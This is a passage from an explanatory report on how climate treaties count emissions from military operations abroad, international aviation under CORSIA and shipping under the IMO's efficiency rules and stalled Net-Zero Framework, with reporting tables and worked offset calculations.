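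The request about bases had a more practical motive, because the United States had cut its forces overseas since 1990, the baseline year. For example, if its foreign bases emitted 10 million tonnes in 1990 and 6 million by 2010, then under the 7 per cent cut that American negotiators accepted at Kyoto, counting the bases would add 9.3 million tonnes to the country's emissions allowance but only 6 million to its actual emissions. *Climate Treaty* notes that other countries might welcome the request as a sign of responsibility but object once they noticed this effect.

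Wickwire reported that the Pentagon had achieved its three objectives for the treaty and called this "a major victory". NCPA, a free-market think tank that opposed the Protocol, complained that the administration had promised a defence exemption and delivered something different. Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, quoted in *National security and climate change* (2022), concludes from the declassified papers that the exemptions were narrower than either the Pentagon or critics of the agreement wanted. Hermann also disputes the common account that Kyoto gave armed forces a large exemption. The text of the decision supports Hermann, because it does not exempt emissions from a tank on exercise in Texas or a barracks boiler in Lyon.

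The rule can be read narrowly or broadly. In *Climate Change/Military* (March 1998), Steinberg, Stern and colleagues told Clinton that it covered most multilateral military operations, "such as Desert Storm, Bosnia and Grenada". The Security Council had authorised the first two, but not the 1983 invasion of Grenada by the United States and several Caribbean states, which the General Assembly deplored as a flagrant violation of international law. A reading that includes Grenada would cover almost any coalition operation.

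### What states enter in their inventories

The GHG Management Institute explains that a state filling in the memo-item line for these operations may withhold the quantity of fuel and the emission factor if its confidentiality rules require it, but should still report the total emissions. The line was kept when reporting moved to the common reporting tables. The UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026) explains that these tables now form part of every national inventory report under the Paris Agreement.

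Very few states enter a number for emissions from multilateral operations. The table shows what 40 states had entered by 2023, nearly all for emissions in 2021.

| Entry for multilateral operations | Number of states |
|---|---|
| A figure | 3 (France, Slovenia, Spain) |
| "Not occurring" | 23 |
| Not available or not applicable | 5 |
| "Included elsewhere" | 3 (Canada, Netherlands, United States) |
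| "Not estimated" | 2 (Italy, United Kingdom) |
| Two of these labels at once | 2 (Denmark, Germany) |
| Confidential | 1 (Croatia) |
| Nothing reported | 1 (Luxembourg) |

Spain reported 94,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, France 880 and Slovenia 640. The French figure equals five or six flights from Paris to New York, in a year when France had several hundred soldiers in the UN force in Lebanon. Ireland, Austria and Finland also had troops there but entered "not occurring". This may be less dishonest than it looks, because the UN supplies much of the fuel for its peacekeeping forces and often buys it near the mission, so little of it appears in the contributing state's own statistics. But the planes that carry soldiers out and home also burn fuel, and the sale of that fuel should appear in some country's statistics.

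A state that reports these emissions as "included elsewhere" may have put the fuel in its ordinary military category, which counts toward its national total even though the rule would let the state leave the emissions out. It may instead have put the fuel under international bunkers, which the total excludes anyway. The American inventory for 2021 listed 3.2 million tonnes of emissions from military aviation under bunker fuel, more than thirty times what France, Slovenia and Spain together reported for multilateral operations, so the bunker rule is probably the more valuable exemption for an air force.

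Reporting by the three biggest military spenders has not improved since. In *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse*, Alexander examined the 2025 submissions, which cover 2023. The United States had submitted no inventory. Russia again entered "not occurring" for multilateral operations, and China's latest data, for 2021, contained no military emissions.

### The wider military emissions gap

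Researchers use the term "military emissions gap" for the difference between what governments report for their armed forces and what those forces emit. This gap is much larger than this one line. The Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity, tracks it every year. Alexander describes a dataset that compares the reported military emissions of the 60 largest military spenders with the emissions CEOBS would expect.

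CEOBS also grades how accessible each state's data are. *Accounting for the Uncounted* (Kinney, Weir and colleagues, 2025) found that only six states earned a "fair" score in 2025: Germany, Hungary, Norway, Slovakia, Bulgaria and Cyprus. They earned it by giving separate military figures for fuel burned at fixed sites and in vehicles, ships and aircraft. Britain and France scored "poor", and Japan, Poland and Türkiye gave no military data.

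Kinney and colleagues estimate from 2019 data that the world's militaries account for about 5.5 per cent of global emissions. Some of this is already in national totals. The estimate includes supply chains, so it covers the steel in a warship, which the country that made the steel counts under industry. Fuel that an army burns at home may also be counted under a civilian heading, because a state can report military lorries under transport and the heating of bases under buildings. This does not lower the national total, but without a separate military figure, outsiders cannot hold a defence ministry to account.

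Even a published figure can be hard to interpret. Russia reports emissions from its armed forces and other government agencies as one entry. That entry fell from 40 million tonnes in 2020 to 15 million in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and then rose to 42 million in 2023. Alexander suggests that changes in civilian emissions, moving emissions to another category or selective reporting could explain the dip.

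Most of the emissions that no total includes occur abroad. Kinney and colleagues warn that, because inventories are territorial, the state that runs an overseas base and the state that hosts it may both leave out the base's emissions. There is also no framework for reporting emissions from war. They cite an estimate of 237 million tonnes for three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, about a third of it from the fighting itself and much of the rest from fires and future rebuilding.

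None of these figures measures emissions from operations under the UN Charter. The official record of those emissions for 2021 is roughly 95,500 tonnes from three states. Kinney and colleagues also write that no country has to report its military emissions. That is fair if it means separate figures for forces at home, but the 1997 decision uses "shall" for Charter operations, so a missing figure for those operations is harder to excuse.

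### Exemption or division by agreement

The decision contains two models for a joint activity. One exempts the activity if it has the right kind of approval, and the other leaves the participants to divide its emissions among their national accounts.

Under the exemption, states are supposed to measure the emissions, but only three out of forty published a figure. Measurement mostly fails for Charter operations, unlike for bunker fuel. No rule limits the emissions, so a mission can double in size without obliging any state to cut emissions elsewhere. No state is accountable for them, and neither is the UN, which approves many of the missions but is not a Party to the climate convention. States can breach only the duty to report, and a reviewer who doubts an entry of "not occurring" can do little more than ask about it.

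Division by agreement does better on all four. The state that accepts the emissions measures them along with those from the rest of its fuel, and its national target limits them. The state is responsible for them, and if it exceeds its target because of them, it faces the same consequences as for any other excess.

The decision's weak point is that it relies on states agreeing. It has no default for states that cannot agree, and it does not require them to publish what they decide. Disputed territories show how emissions can be miscounted when states disagree. According to Kinney and colleagues, emissions from Crimea are counted twice because Russia has reported them since 2016 and Ukraine still reports them too. Taiwan's emissions are not counted at all, because China claims Taiwan but does not report them, and Taiwan cannot file an inventory of its own.

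Participants can also agree to assign the emissions to whichever of them has the weakest target or none. Germany had a binding Kyoto target, but the United States did not, because it never ratified the Protocol. If the two had assigned the emissions from American training in Bavaria to the United States, as Wickwire envisaged, Germany's total would have fallen and no binding target would have covered the emissions removed from it. Dividing emissions by agreement therefore limits a joint activity's emissions only when every participant has a binding target.

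The Paris Agreement changed the treatment of these emissions less than it might have. Roll Call's *U.S. Military and Its Carbon Exemption* (2015) relayed a report that states would not have to cut military emissions but would not be automatically exempt either. A government can choose to include its missions in its pledge.

### Should contributors have to count a common mission?

The main defence of the exemption is fairness. Peace in Lebanon benefits many countries that send no soldiers. If Spain had to count its 94,000 tonnes, it would need to cut that much elsewhere, while a state that kept its troops at home would face no extra cuts. Governments also cannot foresee crises when they set targets a decade ahead, and armed forces depend heavily on fuel. The Ashbrook Center's *Global Warming vs. US National Security* cited an internal Pentagon memo, according to which a 10 per cent cut in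 fuel would significantly reduce ground forces' readiness, ships' time at sea and flying hours.

The tax would be small, though. At a carbon price of 80 euros a tonne, Spain would pay about 7.5 million euros for its 94,000 tonnes, well under a tenth of one per cent of its military budget. A government is very unlikely to abandon a mission over that. For a war on the scale of Desert Storm, the tax would be far higher and the argument stronger. Low emissions can also be a reason to keep the exemption. Steinberg and colleagues put all American military operations and training at 0.8 per cent of national carbon emissions, and argued that exempting them from a domestic scheme would barely affect the country's ability to meet its target.

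The need for rapid decisions is a weaker argument for excluding these emissions. States file their inventories about two years after the emissions occur, and Kyoto judged its targets over periods of five years or more, so commanders would not have had to wait for an emissions calculation before acting. The difficulty of measuring emissions abroad does not justify the exclusion either, because states must still report them, and a government that can produce a figure for the memo item can add it to its total. NATO published a method for calculating its own emissions in 2023, although the method does not yet cover all the operational emissions of NATO-led missions.

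Secrecy is a better reason for caution, since fuel use can reveal how intensively a force is operating. But reporting rules already let states combine figures to protect military information. Critics whom Kinney and colleagues cite add that anyone can look up military spending and track many naval ships and military aircraft in real time.

Governments could count these emissions in national totals and still be fair to contributors. The UN already divides the cost of peacekeeping among all its members, by a formula that charges rich states more, and governments could divide the tonnes in the same way. Spain would then count a small share of every mission's emissions, and so would states that sent nobody. This would have been difficult under the Kyoto Protocol, because many of those states had no emissions targets.

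At most four of the 40 states claimed any emissions under the exemption, although the White House's 1998 reading of the rule suggested that governments would stretch it to cover as many operations as possible. The exemption probably removes too little from their national totals to justify the extra record-keeping, especially since the bunker rule already excludes the long flights. States also face little pressure to complete the reporting line for these operations. CEOBS's *COP31* (2026) noted that the hosts of November's climate conference in Antalya had scheduled no day on peace, unlike the hosts of COP28 and COP29.

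## Aviation under ICAO and the CORSIA offsetting scheme

The Kyoto Protocol required developed countries to pursue limits on aviation emissions through ICAO, and ICAO's members took nineteen years to agree on a scheme. An assembly of 193 states meets every three years to set policy, and a council of 36 runs the agency in between. In the decade after Kyoto, ICAO studied fuel charges and emissions trading but adopted neither as a global rule. In 2010, according to ICAO (2023), the assembly set goals for airlines to improve fuel efficiency by 2 per cent a year and for the sector's net emissions to stay at their 2020 level from 2020 onward.

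The second goal limits net emissions. If traffic grows by 4 per cent a year and efficiency improves by 2 per cent, emissions still grow by about 2 per cent, so airlines can hold net emissions level only by paying for cuts elsewhere. The assembly decided in 2013 to design a scheme for such payments, partly in response to the EU's attempt to charge foreign airlines for their emissions. In 2016 it created the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, or CORSIA. Under CORSIA, airlines buy carbon credits, each of which represents one tonne of CO2 that a project has avoided or removed. They then cancel the credits so that nobody can use them again.

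### How the scheme works

The current rules are in ICAO's *Resolution A42-22*, which the assembly adopted in October 2025. A flight falls under the offsetting rules only if the states at both ends take part. Air France and Delta both owe credits for flights from Paris to New York, but neither Air France nor Air China owes any for Paris to Beijing, because China did not volunteer for the early phases. Airlines competing on the same route are therefore treated equally. But if a state stays out, all its routes are exempt from offsetting, even when the airline is from a state that joined.

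Participation in CORSIA is voluntary until the end of 2026, and rose from 88 states in 2021 to 130 in 2026. From 2027 the scheme will also include every state that had more than 0.5 per cent of international air traffic in 2018, plus any others needed to bring the total to 90 per cent of that traffic. The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries will stay exempt unless they volunteer. China, India, Brazil and Russia, the largest states not yet participating, all have enough traffic to be included. ICAO (2026) forecast 134 participants for 2027.

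| Years | States in the scheme | Baseline | Weight of the airline's own growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 (pilot phase) | Volunteers | 2019 emissions | None |
| 2024–2026 (first phase) | Volunteers | 85% of 2019 emissions | None |
| 2027–2032 (second phase) | Larger aviation states and volunteers | 85% of 2019 emissions | None |
| 2033–2035 (second phase) | Larger aviation states and volunteers | 85% of 2019 emissions | 15% |

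CORSIA exempts very small aircraft, humanitarian, medical and firefighting flights, and airlines that emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year on international flights. A new airline is exempt for three years, or until its emissions exceed 0.1 per cent of the 2019 total if that happens sooner. Military aircraft are outside the scheme because it applies only to civil aviation. Nobody has to offset any of these emissions, or those on routes to states that have not joined, so they can grow freely and the scheme cannot guarantee the goal the assembly designed it to meet.

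The baseline has changed twice. According to GreenAir News, a trade publication, the assembly originally chose the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. The pandemic then grounded much of the world's fleet, which would have made that average far lower than planned. The council switched to 2019 alone for the pilot phase, and in 2022 the assembly set the baseline at 85 per cent of 2019 emissions from 2024 onward. IATA (2022), the airlines' association, said this was not the baseline it would have wanted but supported the deal for the sake of unity.

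Small changes in the baseline make a large difference to how many credits airlines owe. On the routes covered in 2024, airlines emitted about 359 million tonnes in 2019 and 361 million in 2024. Under the pilot rule, which used 2019 emissions as the baseline, they would owe credits for less than 2 million tonnes for 2024. The 2022 decision set the baseline at 85 per cent of 2019 emissions, so they owe credits for nearly 56 million. The 2016 rule used the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. If emissions on these routes fell by half in 2020, that average would have been about 270 million tonnes, and airlines would owe credits for about 92 million. The 2022 decision was therefore much stricter than the pilot rule and probably much weaker than the 2016 rule.

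Each year ICAO calculates the share of covered emissions that lies above the baseline, which it calls the Sector's Growth Factor:

growth factor = (covered emissions this year − 85% of covered emissions in 2019) ÷ covered emissions this year

ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector’s Growth Factor (SGF)* (2025) gives covered emissions of 361,159,641 tonnes for 2024 and a baseline of 305,522,071. The difference is 55,637,570 tonnes, and dividing it by the covered emissions gives a factor of 0.15405257. Every airline then applies the same factor to its own emissions:

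airline's obligation = airline's covered emissions × growth factor

When a state joins, ICAO recalculates the baseline to include 2019 emissions from the newly covered routes. This can perversely reduce the total emissions that airlines must offset. Suppose a state's routes to other members produced 10 million tonnes in 2019 and only 5 million now. When it joins, the baseline rises by 85% of the 2019 figure, or 8.5 million tonnes, but covered emissions rise by only 5 million, so the total that airlines must offset falls by 3.5 million tonnes. Russia, which lost most of its flights to Europe and North America in 2022, could have this effect when it joins.

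Airlines send a verified emissions report to their own state by the end of April each year, according to ICAO (2025). The state passes the totals to ICAO by the end of July and tells each airline how much it must offset by the end of November. An airline can reduce this amount by using approved low-carbon fuels. Airlines settle their obligations three years at a time, and for 2024 to 2026 they have until 31 January 2028 to cancel their credits, according to Normec, a certification company.

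### One airline's obligation for 2024

Suppose an airline emitted 10 million tonnes of CO2 on international flights in 2024, of which 7 million came from covered routes and 3 million from routes to states outside the scheme. Its obligation is:

7,000,000 × 0.15405257 = 1,078,368 tonnes

The airline must cancel about 1.08 million credits, equal to 11 per cent of its international emissions. It has no obligation for the other 89 per cent, of which 3 million tonnes come from exempt routes and 5.9 million fall within the baseline. For a flight from Paris to New York that emits 158 tonnes, an airline must cancel about 24 credits.

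The airline's own record does not affect this calculation. If it emitted 10 million tonnes on the same routes in 2019 and has since cut that by 30 per cent, well below 85 per cent of its 2019 level, it still owes 1.08 million credits. A rival that grew from 2 million tonnes to 7 million owes the same. The rule for 2033 to 2035 would treat them differently and, applied to the 2024 figures, would raise the rival's obligation to about 1.71 million credits.

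Until then, the formula gives airlines little reason to burn less fuel. If this airline cuts one tonne of CO2 on a covered route, all airlines' combined obligations fall by one tonne, but its own obligation falls by only about 0.17 tonnes. Its competitors get the rest of the benefit through a lower growth factor. In 1999, Norway objected to proportional allocation among states for the same reason.

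### What airlines have owed so far

CORSIA's pilot phase required no offsetting because traffic took years to recover from the pandemic. The growth factor for 2024 was the first above zero, so airlines have no offsetting obligation under CORSIA for flights in the first 26 years after the Kyoto Protocol was adopted.

ICAO received reports of about 597 million tonnes of CO2 from international flights in 2024, up 12.6 per cent on 2023. About 60 per cent of this came from routes covered by CORSIA's offsetting requirements. Airlines have to offset 55.6 million tonnes, or about 9 per cent of the total.

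ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026) reports IATA's 30 October estimate that airlines will have to offset between 169.5 and 214.8 million tonnes for 2024 to 2026. Of that, between 114 and 159 million tonnes is for 2025 and 2026 together. IATA expects a somewhat lower growth factor in 2026 than in 2025, because geopolitical disruption has reduced air traffic and Dominica and Viet Nam joined, which raised the baseline. If total emissions stayed near their 2024 level, even 214.8 million tonnes would be only about 12 per cent of emissions over the three years.

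On CORSIA's tenth anniversary, IATA credited the scheme with a larger effect, expecting it to have "mitigated" about 200 million tonnes by the end of 2026, according to ATC News' *Ten Years After CORSIA, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework for Aviation* (2026). But that is roughly the amount airlines will be required to offset by then, and they have another thirteen months to meet the requirement. At the end of October, only about 43 million credits were tagged as usable under CORSIA, fewer than airlines needed for 2024 alone.

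CAPA's *IATA*, a bulletin from an aviation research firm, reports that host governments had authorised about 72 million credits by August 2026, which left a gap of around 150 million. IATA formed an alliance to increase the supply, with a target of 225 to 250 million credits by spring 2027. ICAO joined it in October, according to IATA's *ICAO Joins Supporting Alliance for CORSIA EEU Supply* (2026). This puts ICAO in an awkward position, because its council decides which credits are good enough and the pressure to approve weak ones is greatest during a shortage.

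IATA's chief economist, Marie Owens Thomsen, estimated that the first phase would generate 4 to 5 billion dollars. Spread over 200 million credits, that implies a price of about 20 to 25 dollars each. The airline's 24 credits for the Paris to New York flight would then cost between 480 and 600 dollars, or about two dollars a passenger on an aircraft carrying 250 people. Avoiding a tonne of CO2 would save the airline about four dollars in credits, or roughly 12 dollars per tonne of fuel. Airlines already try to save fuel because it is expensive, and 12 dollars would add very little to its price.

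### How a credit enters a national account

Airlines may use credits only from programmes that ICAO's council has approved on the advice of a technical panel. By April 2026 the council had approved ten for the first phase. The government of the country where a project takes place must also issue a letter authorising its credits. These letters are the main bottleneck, because a government that signs one promises to adjust its own climate accounts.

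The change is called a corresponding adjustment. Suppose Ghana has pledged to keep its emissions to 60 million tonnes in a certain year. A programme that replaces wood-burning stoves avoids 2 million tonnes, bringing Ghana's measured emissions to 59 million. If Ghana keeps the cuts, it meets its pledge with a million tonnes to spare. If it authorises their sale to airlines, it must add the 2 million back and judge its pledge against 61 million, which puts it a million over. Ghana makes this correction in a separate balance for tracking the pledge, so its inventory still shows the 59 million tonnes it emitted.

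Without the adjustment, Ghana and the airlines would both claim the same 2 million tonnes of emissions cuts. The climate convention's members completed the rules for these transfers in November 2024. ICAO describes the host country's authorisation as a key requirement for preventing double counting.

So aviation's separate scheme still depends on national accounts. For the flight from Paris to New York, a state that sold the credits adds 24 tonnes to the emissions balance for its pledge, while the other 134 tonnes enter no state's total. The market in credits therefore allocates some of aviation's emissions to states. Under CORSIA, Ghana can be paid to accept responsibility for part of a flight between France and the United States, which none of the eight options of 1996 would have assigned to it.

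Governments have good reason to hesitate, because a state that sells its cheapest cuts may have to make more expensive ones to meet its pledge. A price that looks attractive today could turn out to be too low. By August 2026 host countries had issued only 42 letters. The 2025 assembly encouraged governments to issue them faster, but ICAO can't compel them to and has no authority over their climate accounts. If a government signs a letter and then fails to make the adjustment, both the government and the airline will have claimed the same tonne.

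An adjustment also does little if the seller's pledge is very loose. A state that expects to emit 50 million tonnes under a pledge of 60 million can sell 5 million credits, report 55 million, and still meet its pledge. The transfer would look correct in the accounts, but the seller would not have to make any further cuts to replace those it sold. Similarly, Germany could pass emissions to the United States under Kyoto's rule on joint operations, and nobody had to cut them.

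A credit may also not represent a real cut in emissions. Credits are calculated by comparing actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the project. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the developer earns more by assuming higher emissions without the project. Studies of earlier credits, particularly from forest protection, have often found that projects claimed much larger cuts than they achieved. ICAO's eligibility criteria are meant to exclude such credits, and they have some effect. ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 17* (2025) records a complaint from Russia that programmes whose features are set by its national laws have difficulty meeting the criteria.

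The credits airlines buy for 2024 to 2026 must meet strict criteria, but they may not all represent real cuts. If half do, the obligation for 2024 offsets 28 million tonnes, or under 5 per cent of international aviation's emissions that year. A corresponding adjustment stops the seller from claiming the same tonne, but it doesn't show whether the project avoided that tonne.

### The 2050 goal

In 2022 the assembly adopted a second, much larger goal, net-zero carbon emissions from international aviation by 2050. The resolution encourages states to "work together to strive to achieve" this goal, according to CANSO (2022), the association of air traffic control providers. The goal is collective and aspirational, and according to ICAO (2023) it assigns no specific obligations or emissions reductions to individual states. Each state contributes within its own timeframe. China aims for carbon neutrality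 before 2060 and India for net zero by 2070, so these terms let both countries support the goal without changing their national target dates.

A state can therefore increase its aviation emissions until 2050 without breaching anything. No government has been assigned a share of the goal, so if the world misses it, no individual government will have fallen short. By May 2026, 154 states had submitted action plans, but they write these themselves. ICAO members also agreed in 2023 on a vision of cutting emissions by 5 per cent by 2030 through cleaner fuels, again without dividing the task among states.

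ICAO estimates that cleaner fuels will need about $3.2 trillion of investment by 2050, hundreds of times what CORSIA is likely to raise in its first phase. CORSIA ends in 2035 unless the assembly extends it, and the council must review by the end of 2032 whether to extend, change or terminate it.

At the 2025 ICAO assembly, environmental groups proposed interim targets for years such as 2030, 2035 and 2040 to make the 2050 goal easier to check. They also asked ICAO to set targets for aviation's non-CO2 warming effects, which neither CORSIA nor the 2050 goal covers. Both proposals received minimal support from states, according to *ICAO Assembly/42* (2025), a report by the aviation industry group ATAG.

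### What the large states want

Some large states objected to CORSIA from the beginning. In 2016 Argentina, India, Russia and Venezuela filed reservations to the resolution that created it, according to ICAO's list of that year's reservations. A reservation is a formal statement that a state does not accept part of a text. After the 2022 assembly adopted the new baseline and the 2050 goal, Brazil, China, Russia and Venezuela filed reservations, but India did not, according to ICAO's *Resolutions*.

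China softened its position at the assembly of September and October 2025. It had submitted a paper asking ICAO to revise the baseline through its periodic reviews. But after the plenary approved the texts, the Chinese delegation said it was willing to narrow its reservations and reconsider its view of the 2050 goal. It explained that the resolutions offered more support for implementation and better reflected China's views on fairness. ATAG called the new position a significant shift after fifteen years of objections. The timing makes sense, because Chinese airlines come under the offsetting rules in 2027 and the government has more to gain from shaping the rules than from rejecting them.

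India's paper to the same assembly addressed how airlines should divide their obligations when they merge or split, an administrative question that matters mostly to a country that expects to apply the rules. Pakistan was more critical and argued that the revised baseline would impose costs on developing states.

The United States criticised some of ICAO's climate work and defended other parts. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the ICAO assembly that the organisation was wasting "critical resources" on social programmes and climate finance, GreenAir News reported. He did not mention CORSIA or the 2050 goal. In a paper submitted to the same assembly, the United States described ICAO's existing climate framework as robust to support its argument that governments did not need to impose new taxes on air travel. A group of countries had been promoting such taxes to raise climate finance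 for poorer nations.

The African and Arab groups, which represent 54 and 21 states, also defended CORSIA as the only global carbon measure for aviation and warned against additional taxes or regional schemes. The assembly's executive committee recorded an "overwhelming concern" about taxes. Part of CORSIA's appeal is probably that it costs so little compared with the alternatives.

The EU has tried to keep both CORSIA and its own carbon price. Together with its member states and several other governments, it presented a paper to ICAO's 2025 assembly that affirmed CORSIA as the only global market-based measure for aviation. In 2026 it was considering proposals to extend its emissions trading scheme to cover flights to destinations within 5,000 kilometres, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026). In July ICAO warned that the extension, planned for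 2029, could make airlines pay twice and undermine CORSIA. The EU can answer that endorsing CORSIA as the only global measure doesn't rule out a regional one. Most other states had a different reading in mind, since the resolution presents CORSIA as a way to avoid a patchwork of national and regional schemes.

### The case for CORSIA and the case against

IATA's first argument for the scheme is that more than 130 countries take part in a measure that treats all airlines on a route alike. IATA expects coverage to rise from 60 per cent of international emissions in 2024 to about 85 per cent from 2027, and says the scheme could raise up to 120 billion dollars by 2035 for projects that cut or remove emissions. Coverage by route also avoids the risk that a state with strict national rules would lose traffic to airlines from a more lenient state.

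Some environmentalists accept part of this case. EDF, an American environmental group, welcomed the 2022 decisions and argued that the 2050 goal would influence national policies and encourage investment in cleaner fuel. States can also tighten a weak scheme after joining it, as they did when the assembly lowered the baseline from 100 to 85 per cent of 2019 emissions. The assembly adjusted other parts of the formula in the same package, but none of these changes reopened the question of which state a flight belongs to.

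The campaign group Transport & Environment made the opposite case in *UN body ICAO hails empty goal and cheap offsetting scheme*. It calculated in 2022 that airlines would offset only 22 per cent of international emissions in 2030, adding 1.70 euros to a ticket from Europe to the United States. Both figures look reasonable. If the scheme covers 85 per cent of emissions in 2030 and emissions are 15 per cent above their 2019 level, airlines will have to offset 22 per cent of the total. Current price estimates imply a similar ticket increase of about two dollars.

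The group's harsher claim, that the offsets bring no environmental gains, goes further than the evidence. Some credits surely represent real cuts, and the authorisation rule should make the new ones better than many old ones. But the group is right that a charge of this size will not change how airlines operate. CORSIA can affect the climate mainly through the projects it pays for, so its value depends on the quality of the credits and the sellers' adjustments, neither of which ICAO controls once it has approved a programme.

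The 85 per cent coverage figure describes the routes included in the scheme, not the share of emissions that airlines must offset. At the 2024 growth factor, airlines would offset about 13 per cent of emissions if coverage rose to 85 per cent. The rest would remain free of charge because the scheme requires offsets only for growth above a baseline.

### Who answers for a flight under CORSIA

CORSIA has made data on aviation emissions far better than they were in the 1990s. States reported data covering 99 per cent of international aviation's CO2 for 2024, and ICAO publishes emissions for each airline and each pair of states. With these figures, anyone could now split the emissions from every route equally between the countries at its two ends. Lack of data was a serious argument against some of the allocation options in 1996, but it is no longer a serious argument against allocating aviation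 emissions by route.

CORSIA puts a price on growth in emissions but does not cap the CO2 that aircraft emit. Airlines can fly as much as they like if they buy enough credits, and most of their emissions require no credits. The scheme can fairly be called a limit on net emissions from covered routes, provided the credits are sound.

Each airline is responsible for its own credits, and the state to which ICAO's rules attribute the airline calculates how many it owes and enforces the obligation. This resembles the 1996 option of allocating emissions by the operator's nationality, except that the state does not add the airline's emissions to its national total. If Norway's airline doubles its emissions and buys the required credits, Norway has met CORSIA's requirements and its climate accounts do not change. Only states that sell credits have to count any of the tonnes in their own accounts.

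The penalty for a breach depends on national law. The resolution requests that states adopt rules to enforce compliance, so an airline that fails to cancel its credits could face a heavy fine in one country and very little in another. The resolution sets no penalty for a state that does not enforce the rules. A volunteer state can also leave at the start of any year if it gives notice by the previous 30 June. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, any member may notify the agency that its national practice differs from an international standard.

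No airline has yet reached a deadline for cancelling credits, so enforcement is untested. If too few credits are available in January 2028, regulators in more than a hundred countries will have to decide whether to penalise airlines for failing to buy credits that other governments have not authorised.

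## Shipping under the IMO and the stalled Net-Zero Framework

The IMO set binding efficiency rules for ships years before ICAO set any for aircraft, but it has never charged anyone for emissions. Its members approved a charge in April 2025 but have since twice postponed adopting it, most recently on 4 December 2026.

The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC), which is open to every member state, makes its climate rules by amending Annex VI of MARPOL, the air pollution annex of the convention on pollution from ships. Maritime Review, a trade magazine, reports that the annex has 108 Parties, with 97 per cent of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, so an amendment applies to nearly every large ship.

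| Adopted | Measure | Numbers | Binding on ships? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Design index for new ships | CO2 per tonne-mile 10% below older ships from 2015, 20% from 2020, 30% from 2025 for most types | Yes |
| 2016 | Fuel-data system | Yearly fuel reports from 2019 | Yes |
| 2018 | First climate strategy | Total emissions at least 50% below 2008 by 2050 | No |
| 2021 | Efficiency index for existing ships and a yearly rating from A to E | In effect from 2023 | Yes, but a bad rating brings no fine |
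| 2023 | Revised strategy | At least 20% below 2008 by 2030, at least 70% by 2040, net zero by or around 2050 | No |

The rules of 2011 were the first binding climate rules for an entire industry worldwide. Five states voted against them, including China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. In simplified form, the design index is:

design index = CO2 emitted per hour ÷ (carrying capacity × speed)

A bulk carrier that emits 5 tonnes of CO2 an hour while moving 100,000 tonnes at 14 knots scores about 3.6 grams per tonne-mile. The index applies only to new ships, and ships often last 25 years. It also sets no limit on how far a ship sails.

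Both strategies measure progress from 2008. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that, by the IMO's newest figure, the carbon intensity of international shipping in 2025 was 33.1 per cent below its 2008 level. Carbon intensity here is emissions divided by the product of ships' carrying capacity and the distance they sailed. If that product has grown by 49 per cent since 2008, total emissions are unchanged. The fleet's carrying capacity has roughly doubled in that time, although ships now sail more slowly, so total emissions are probably close to their 2008 level.

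The IMO's last full study, published in 2020, estimated that emissions in 2018 were about 90 per cent of the 2008 level. In spring 2026 the committee approved the terms of reference for the next study, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). Until that study is published, nobody can say with much confidence how far shipping is from the 2030 checkpoint.

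### Who enforces the rules

The IMO has no inspectors and can't fine a shipowner. Enforcement falls first to the flag state, the country where the owner has registered the ship. The flag state certifies that the ship meets MARPOL's rules and can punish violations under its own law. Most flag states delegate inspections to classification societies, private companies such as DNV and Lloyd's Register. Flag states also compete for fees from owners, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

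Port states can enforce the rules when a flag state is lenient. When a foreign ship calls, port officers can board it, examine its certificates and, if they find a serious fault, detain it until the owner fixes the problem. MARPOL also requires its Parties to give ships from non-Parties "no more favourable treatment", so an owner gains little by registering a ship in a state outside the convention.

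This system works much better for equipment and paperwork than for emissions. An officer can see at once whether a ship has its efficiency certificate. If a ship gets an E in the yearly rating, or a D three years running, its owner must write an improvement plan and the flag state must approve it. The ship can keep sailing meanwhile. DNV's *IMO MEPC 84* (2026) notes that the committee has begun the second phase of a review of these operating rules, focusing on the efficiency plans that ships carry.

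Port inspections also depend on the IMO applying one set of rules to all ships, which conflicts with the climate convention's principle that rich countries should do more. A lighter rule for ships registered in developing countries would exempt much of the fleet, because Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of it. A Greek or Japanese owner could claim the exemption by registering ships there.

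In 2011 the committee applied the design index to ships of every flag, but let any flag state waive it for ships ordered in the first four years, and added a duty to promote technical help for developing countries. Because rich and poor states could use the same waiver, the treaty did not have to divide them into two classes. The Net-Zero Framework would similarly charge every ship at the same rates, and part of the revenue would go to poorer countries.

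### The framework approved in April 2025

The framework has two main elements, a global fuel standard and a price on emissions (IMO, 2025). It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce 85 per cent of international shipping's CO2 (Port Technology, *IMO approves global shipping net-zero regulations*, 2025).

The fuel standard limits a ship's greenhouse gas fuel intensity over a year:

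fuel intensity (grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule) = greenhouse gases from the ship's fuel ÷ energy the ship used

The calculation is "well-to-wake", so it includes emissions from extracting and refining the fuel as well as burning it. If it counted only burning, a shipowner could switch to hydrogen made from coal and report almost no emissions. But counting refining means the charge would also cover emissions that the refinery's host country already counts in its national total.

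Each year has an easier base target and a harder direct compliance target, both relative to the 2008 average of 93.3 grams per megajoule.

| Year | Base target | Direct compliance target |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4% cut (89.6 g/MJ) | 17% cut (77.4 g/MJ) |
| 2030 | 8% cut (85.8 g/MJ) | 21% cut (73.7 g/MJ) |
| 2035 | 30% cut (65.3 g/MJ) | 43% cut (53.2 g/MJ) |

A ship that misses a target makes up the difference with remedial units, each covering one tonne of CO2 equivalent. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the units for 2028 to 2030 cost $380 a tonne for emissions above the base target and $100 a tonne for emissions between the base target and a stricter one. A ship that beats the stricter target earns surplus units. Sidley's *The International Maritime Organization Net Zero Framework* (2025) explains that the owner can save these for up to two years, sell them to a ship that has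 missed the base target, or cancel them voluntarily.

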